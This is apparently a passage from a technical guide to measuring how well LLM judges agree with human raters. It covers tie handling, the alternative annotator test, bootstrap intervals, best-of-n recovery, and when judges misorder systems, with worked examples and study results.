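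Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They compared the usual method of choosing a judge with one based on every rating a person would consider reasonable. The judge chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse at its intended task, such as deciding which outputs to filter.

That figure depends partly on assumptions, because the existing datasets recorded only one choice per rater. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a rater who chose one option would also have accepted another, and they tried a range of values based on how the language models behaved. The results show that forcing raters to choose one option can seriously mislead an evaluator, but they don't show how often this happens.

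The simplest remedy for pairwise comparisons is to offer a tie option with a clear definition, such as "a reasonable reader could prefer either answer". Without a definition, some people will use the tie for equal quality and others for uncertainty. If an evaluator already has forced choices, collecting judgments both with and without the tie option for a small subset can help correct the rest. In tests by Guerdan and colleagues, 100 items with both kinds of judgment worked almost as well as complete data.

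### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a pass-or-fail test of whether a judge matches people closely enough to be a reasonable alternative to hiring another annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled items.

For ordered pairs, the test works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each pair, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with the person left out.
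2. Calculate the share of pairs on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The judge wins if its share is still significantly higher.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

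Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. Suppose that on 100 pairs the judge and one annotator do equally well on 70, the judge does better on 12, and the annotator does better on 18. The judge does at least as well on 82% of pairs and the annotator on 88%, so the judge is 6 points behind, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. The judge counts as beating this annotator with an allowance of 20 points but not with one of 10. Passing can therefore mean only that the judge is unlikely to be much worse than a person.

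The test can still be demanding. Even with the 20-point allowance, none of the six models Calderon and colleagues tried passed it on expert comparisons of MT-Bench chatbot conversations. GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator 77% of the time, yet it beat none of the three experts. Draws count in the judge's favour in that 77%, as they do in relaxed agreement. The models date from 2024. Each conversation pair had only about two labels, so there was usually just one other expert to compare with.

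Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always predicted the majority vote would do at least as well as every annotator on every item. So under their standard, too, a judge can do better than individual people, and it gains by copying any bias that most annotators share. Random disagreement makes their test harder to pass, because a judge can't reliably win when the labels it has to match are inconsistent. It has a different effect when an evaluator compares a judge's agreement with the majority to agreement between individuals.

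### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, agreement on a sample of pairs only estimates agreement on future pairs. For 300 independent pairs and 80% agreement, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 75.5% to 84.5%.

If the 300 pairs come from 100 three-output triplets, this interval is probably too narrow, because pairs from the same triplet share outputs, an input and often an annotator. If the results for any two pairs in a triplet have correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2r. With r = 0.3, that factor is 1.6 and the standard error rises to 2.9 points, so the interval widens to 74.3–85.7%. The 300 pairs then give the same precision as about 188 independent ones.

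Triplets can still be a good use of annotators' time. The 100 triplets contain 300 outputs to read, which would make only 150 separate pairs. At 80% agreement, the standard error would be 3.3 points for those pairs, compared with 2.9 for the triplets. Assuming that reading takes up most of the time, triplets are more efficient as long as r is below 0.5.

#### Resampling whole inputs

An evaluator doesn't need to know r, because a bootstrap accounts for it automatically. With 100 triplets, the procedure is:

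1. Draw 100 triplets at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the pairs from each triplet drawn, and recalculate agreement.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing individual pairs instead of whole triplets would treat the pairs as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow. If several triplets share an input, the evaluator should draw inputs and keep all the data for each input drawn.

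Accounting for comparisons that share a source figure sometimes changes the interval only slightly. *ReFigBench* resampled whole source figures 5,000 times and found an interval of 70.7% to 74.1% for the judge's agreement. Treating all 2,990 comparisons as independent would give about 70.8% to 74.0%. There were about three comparisons per figure, so the correlation between comparisons from the same figure must have been well below 0.3. These comparisons usually involved different systems' slides, which may explain the low correlation.

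Other studies have many labels but few inputs. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* tested its judges against 600 human verdicts, but these came from five people comparing answers to only 20 prompts. Resampling the prompts gave standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06 for judges whose scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32. Most of the differences between the judges could therefore be due to the choice of prompts.

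Resampling inputs keeps the same annotators and judge verdicts, so the interval doesn't reflect how much the result would change with other annotators or another run of the judge. With only three annotators, one unusually harsh person can shift the human order.

#### Comparing two judges

Two judges' confidence intervals can overlap even when one judge is clearly better. The same pairs are usually hard for both judges, so the evaluator should look at the pairs that only one of them gets right.

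Suppose judge A agrees with people on 80% of 300 pairs and judge B on 84%. Only B agrees with them on 24 pairs, and only A does on 12. The difference of 4 points has a standard error of 2.0, compared with 3.1 if the judges had been tested on separate samples. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just above 0 to about 8 points, so B is probably better, but perhaps by very little. If the pairs come from triplets, the evaluator can resample whole triplets and recalculate the difference each time.

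#### Spending a small labelling budget

An evaluator with few human labels has to choose between labelling many pairs once and labelling fewer pairs several times. Majority labels are less noisy, but single labels on more pairs can give a more precise estimate of agreement.

Suppose annotators agree with one another on 80% of pairs, as in the first example, and a judge orders 90% of pairs correctly. The judge's expected agreement with one annotator is 81.0%. An evaluator can recover the 90% by subtracting the annotator's error rate (11.3 points) from the 81.0% and dividing the result by the annotator's accuracy minus that error rate (0.775). With 300 labels spread over 300 pairs, the standard error of the corrected figure is 2.9 points. Using the same number of labels for majority votes of three annotators on 100 pairs gives a standard error of 3.6 points.

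This correction relies on the assumptions behind the reliability formula and on a good estimate of how often annotators agree. The evaluator therefore needs a second label on a reasonable number of pairs. The 154 overlapping pairs in the slide study would be too few for a useful correction, because their interval of 51% to 67% for human agreement implies that each annotator finds the correct order anywhere from 58% to 79% of the time.

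## Whether agreement predicts good decisions

Teams mostly use judges to pick the best of several outputs for one input or to rank the systems that produce them. The same agreement rate can be good enough for one purpose but not the other. Every mistake reaches a user when a judge picks outputs, whereas random mistakes mostly cancel out over many inputs when it ranks systems. A consistent preference for one system's style still biases the ranking, however many inputs are used.

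### Picking the best of several outputs

In best-of-n selection, a system produces n answers to the same prompt and a judge chooses which one the user sees. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures success by "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge captures:

(quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

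Each quality is an average over prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge that picks at random and 100% for one that always picks the best answer.

When each prompt has two answers and the quality gap g between them is the same for every prompt, recovery equals twice the half-credit agreement minus 1. This is because a correct pick is g/2 better than a random pick is on average, and a wrong pick is g/2 worse. For example, 80% agreement yields 60% of the possible gain over random picking.

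When the gaps differ, each pair counts toward recovery in proportion to its gap. Suppose three pairs have gaps of 4, 1 and 1. A judge that is right only on the first pair has 33% agreement and 33% recovery. A judge that is right only on the other two has 67% agreement but −33% recovery, which is worse than picking at random.

With more answers, the relationship depends on how quality and scores vary. Landesberg works out a simple case in which both are normally distributed, the judge never ties, and ρ is the correlation between them within a prompt. An answer's expected quality is then ρ times its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The top-scoring answer therefore captures a share ρ of the possible gain. In the same model, the judge orders a share ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly. Putting the two together gives the recovery for each level of agreement:

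| Agreement on pairs from the same prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

At 80% agreement, recovery is higher here than in the equal-gap case because the judge makes most of its mistakes on small gaps, where they make little difference. Real judges can recover much less than this table shows because they give some outputs the same score.

#### A test on 5,000 prompts

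Landesberg tested a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, all from Meta's Llama models. Two came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
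| Correlation with the reference scores, all answers pooled | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs the judge tied | 67% |
| Agreement with ties excluded | 67.6% |
| Half-credit agreement | 55.2% |
| Prompts where the judge picked the best answer | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Despite a correlation of 0.47, the judge captured only about a fifth of the possible gain and found the best answer only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. A team that saw only the correlation might have thought the judge was good enough to use. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts, so chance usually played a part in the choice. The two agreement figures in the table imply strict agreement of roughly 20% and relaxed agreement of roughly 90%.

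The reference scores came from GPT-5, not people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark built on the same kind of data, with reference scores from GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. Landesberg's later paper takes its reference scores from that work but names GPT-5 as the judge. In a separate test on 40 prompts in the later paper, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the gain by scoring answers separately, so the 21% may be GPT-4.1-nano's result.

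Other judges did better. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, whose close relationship to GPT-5 may have helped it match the reference. The five judges ranked in the same order by pooled correlation as by recovery, so the correlation was a reasonable guide to which judge was best but a poor guide to how much any of them would help. The problem also arose without model-written labels. On 512 mathematics prompts with objectively right or wrong answers, recovery was 30%.

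#### Why pooling prompts inflates the figure

Suppose people score two answers to an easy question 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard question 4 and 3. A judge scores them 8, 9, 3 and 4, so it picks the worse answer to each question. Its agreement within questions is 0%. But pooling the four answers adds four pairs that compare an answer to the easy question with an answer to the hard one, and the judge orders all four correctly. Pooled agreement is 67%, and the pooled correlation is 0.92.

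The effect on agreement grows with the number of questions. With 100 questions and two answers to each, only 100 of the 19,900 pairs contain answers to the same question. The other pairs mostly test how well the judge identifies questions that tend to get good answers, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Landesberg's figures show how large this effect can be. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. If r_b is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and r_w is the correlation within prompts, the pooled correlation is

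r_b × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_w × √(0.26 × 0.19)

With r_w at 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. So a judge that couldn't tell apart any two answers to the same prompt could still have had a pooled correlation of 0.41.

Using pairs from the same prompt removes this problem, but the choice of answers still matters. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) analysed a small public sample from the earlier benchmark. Pairing 480 answers across prompts gave 111,400 comparisons, and the judge correctly ordered 73.6% of those it didn't tie. Of 49 pairs from the same prompt, the judge didn't tie 26, and it ordered 84.6% of these correctly. But 18 of the 26 included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the judge ordered all of those correctly. It ordered only four of the other eight correctly.

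Adding deliberately bad answers can also inflate recovery. When Landesberg added one to the four answers for each prompt, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four.

#### Whether direct comparison helps

Landesberg also had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers head to head, with ties allowed, and compared the results with the separate scores for the same pairs.

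| Format | Pairs tied | Half-credit agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference ranked one answer higher. Direct comparison matched the reference on 78.5% of these pairs, so the answers differed in ways a judge could detect.

The improvement is hard to interpret for two reasons. If the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, part of the gain is due to a better model rather than the format. The recovery figures are almost exactly twice the half-credit agreement, minus 1, so they apparently give every pair equal weight. Direct comparison was more accurate on large gaps than on small ones (94.1% against 66.3%), so weighting pairs by gap would probably raise its recovery.

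Direct comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, where the judge compared all six pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the gain with direct comparison and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with direct comparison and 79.8% with separate scores. Direct comparison also used at least twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process). These samples are small, and a larger analysis with incomplete comparisons favoured direct comparison. A result from pairs may therefore not carry over to a choice among four answers.

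An evaluator should also measure how often the judge picks the best answer, since the judge that ranks best overall may not be the best at choosing first place. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI judges and a human panel ranked research proposals for 20 questions. GPT-4.1's full rankings agreed most with the panel's, but Claude Sonnet picked the panel's favourite slightly more often, on 60% of questions. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

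A team could also send doubtful cases to people or to a better judge. In Landesberg's data, the gap between the top two scores was a poor way to identify these cases, because it was nearly always zero. When a quarter of prompts could go to the better judge, choosing them by this gap captured 5% of the possible benefit. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26%.

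### Ranking systems

Random errors shrink a system's lead but don't reverse it, as long as the judge is right more than half the time. Suppose people prefer system A to system B on a share w of inputs, and the judge matches each human verdict with probability a, whichever system won. The judge will then prefer A on a share

½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½)

If w is 70% and a is only 65%, the judge prefers A on 56% of inputs, and enough inputs will reveal A's lead.

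Errors that favour one system can reverse the ranking. Suppose people prefer A on 55% of inputs and the judge agrees with them on 80%. If, in every 100 comparisons, the judge gives B 15 that people gave to A, and gives A only 5 that people gave to B, A's share falls to 45%. This judge has the higher agreement rate but puts the systems in the wrong order, and testing more inputs would only make the wrong result look more certain.

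#### When an accurate judge reorders the leaders

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge's labels agree with the true ones on a share r of outputs, the score it gives a system can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. The judge is therefore certain to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, that is 20 percentage points, far more than usually separates leading systems.

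Large errors also occur in practice. Dorner and colleagues took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and replaced the correct answers with those of Llama 3 70B, which is right 79% of the time. Rescoring ten leading models from 2024 with this answer key substantially changed their ranking. Llama was one of the ten, and it necessarily gets full marks when scored against its own answers.

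A judge can give the better of two systems a lower score when both are more accurate than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two systems answer all of those and some others correctly. System X is right on 90% of the full set and system Y on 95%. Each system matches the judge when the system and the judge are both right (80% of questions) and when they are both wrong (10% for X and 5% for Y). The judge therefore scores X at 90% and Y at 85%, reversing their true order.

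This test required the judge to answer the questions itself, which can be harder than recognising the better of two answers. The result gives reason for caution about using a weaker model to judge stronger ones, but it does not estimate how often preference rankings are wrong.

An evaluator can correct a judge's bias by having people label a small sample, using those labels to estimate the judge's average error for each system, and subtracting it. But Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the system under test, using it can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. In their experiments, the reduction was usually smaller.

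#### A preregistered test with five judges

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether judges that disagree with people on many individual outputs still rank systems correctly. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. Five judges compared pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and if a judge's two verdicts conflicted, Han and Kim recorded a tie. Each contest had one human vote for a winner.

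| Judge | Cohen's kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | System pairs reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.217, so verdict-level agreement was low, as they expected, but the median tau was only 0.667, so the rankings were less reliable than they had predicted.

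The results for the best two judges show that a judge can agree poorly with individual votes and still produce a good ranking. One person's vote is a noisy label, and much of that noise cancels out over thousands of contests. Ranking the judges by kappa also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by tau, so kappa was useful for comparing them. But a team could not have predicted from a kappa of 0.2 that six pairs would be reversed rather than two.

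More verdicts would not have made the weaker judges reliable. On 23 pairs of systems, people preferred one system by at least 60% to 40%. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably reproduced the human preference on 22 of these pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to do so on 16, even with the largest samples available (up to 100 verdicts). Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so this result may not reflect how well it can judge.

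A team without human votes might check one judge against another. This helped when one judge was bad. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner, and only seven were right. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, but gave no answer for the other 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from checking each other, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one. Agreement between judges can therefore catch an unreliable judge, but it is a poor substitute for human labels.

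Han and Kim's study covers only nine systems, and the researchers dropped a planned sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some of the results. The votes also measure what users liked, which isn't always what was correct. Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth while voters ranked it seventh, and it's unclear from the data which ranking was right.

#### Similar agreement, different rankings

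Judges with almost the same agreement rate can produce different rankings. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare data analyses by 12 language models, then had three judges assess 500 of the same pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with human votes | Rank correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

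Models appeared only about 83 times each on average, so chance could explain some of the spread. But even the best of these correlations is modest, and the disagreements followed a pattern. People chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of pairs, while the judges did so in 56.7% on average. A model that makes many charts would therefore rank higher with people than with the judges.

A judge that disagrees with human annotators isn't always wrong. In 37 pairs of reports, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, and the judges did so 67.6% to 78.4% of the time. The judges decided which report was more correct, so this doesn't prove that they chose better, but it does show that a team has to decide whether it wants to predict users' choices or find the soundest analysis.

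Results in other areas are also a reason to test system rankings directly. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that a judge that does well on individual outputs doesn't always rank systems well. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, the judges' rank correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

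### Whether close pairs should count less

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that counting every pair equally gives too much weight to close pairs, which reveal little about whether a judge can produce a good ranking.

The argument uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the stronger output wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the difference in strength. When Δ is 0.1, the stronger output wins 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is hardly surprising. But it wins 95.3% of the time when Δ is 3, so a verdict for the weaker one is then strong evidence of a mistake. Reversing a verdict changes its log-probability by Δ, so a reversal at Δ = 3 counts 30 times as much as one at Δ = 0.1.

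Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs but made mistakes on different pairs. Although their agreement was equal, the more mistakes a judge made on widely separated pairs, the worse its ranking was.

They also had six small models rank 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays, and measured how often each model gave the same verdict when the two texts in a pair swapped positions. This consistency had a correlation of 0.90 with the quality of the model's ranking when measured on the most widely separated pairs, but only 0.25 on the closest pairs. On the reading texts, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking was nearly as good as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which kept 78%. The correlations come from only 12 results, two per model, and they concern consistency, so the simulation is more direct evidence about agreement with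 people.

The argument works well for ranking outputs of very different quality, but it can fail when the task is to choose between strong ones. Suppose people score six outputs 10, 9, 8, 3, 2 and 1. Judge X puts the three strong outputs above the three weak ones but reverses the order within each group. Judge Y orders each group correctly but puts the outputs scored 3 and 2 above all the strong ones.

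| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Human score of its pick from all six | 8 | 3 |
| Human score of its pick from the three strong outputs | 8 | 10 |

Both judges have 60% agreement, but X is clearly better over all six outputs, as Brocai and Becker's argument predicts. If every candidate is strong, however, X picks the worst and Y picks the best. A good modern system will often produce several strong answers to a prompt, and then all the gain from choosing well depends on ordering close pairs correctly. Each mistake lowers quality only slightly, but a judge that can't order close pairs isn't worth using in that situation.

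Close pairs also matter when ranking systems of similar quality. A judge that always picks the longer answer in close pairs will push a wordy system up the ranking. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when leading systems are close together. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) adds that including more systems of varied quality can raise a judge's rank correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

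The best way to weight pairs depends on the use. To estimate the value of picking one of two outputs, an evaluator should weight each pair by its human margin, because the margin measures how much worse the wrong pick is. The evaluator should give the most weight to wide gaps when ranking very different systems, and to close pairs when choosing among strong outputs or systems.

### What to report

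*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends checking agreement on individual labels as well as on system rankings, because a good ranking can hide many wrong labels. An agreement figure is much easier to interpret if the evaluator also reports:

- how they chose the inputs and outputs, whether each triplet has two outputs or three, and whether every comparison stays within one input
- how they handled human ties, including any minimum margin and the number of pairs left out
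- strict and relaxed agreement together
- the share of human-ordered pairs that the judge tied
- the agreement expected from a guessing judge with the same tie rate
- how often a position swap changed the verdict, and how they scored those pairs
- how often people agreed with one another on the same pairs, under the same tie rule
- a confidence interval that treats pairs from the same input as related
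- the intended use, with recovery if the judge will pick outputs, or rank correlation with a human ranking if it will compare systems
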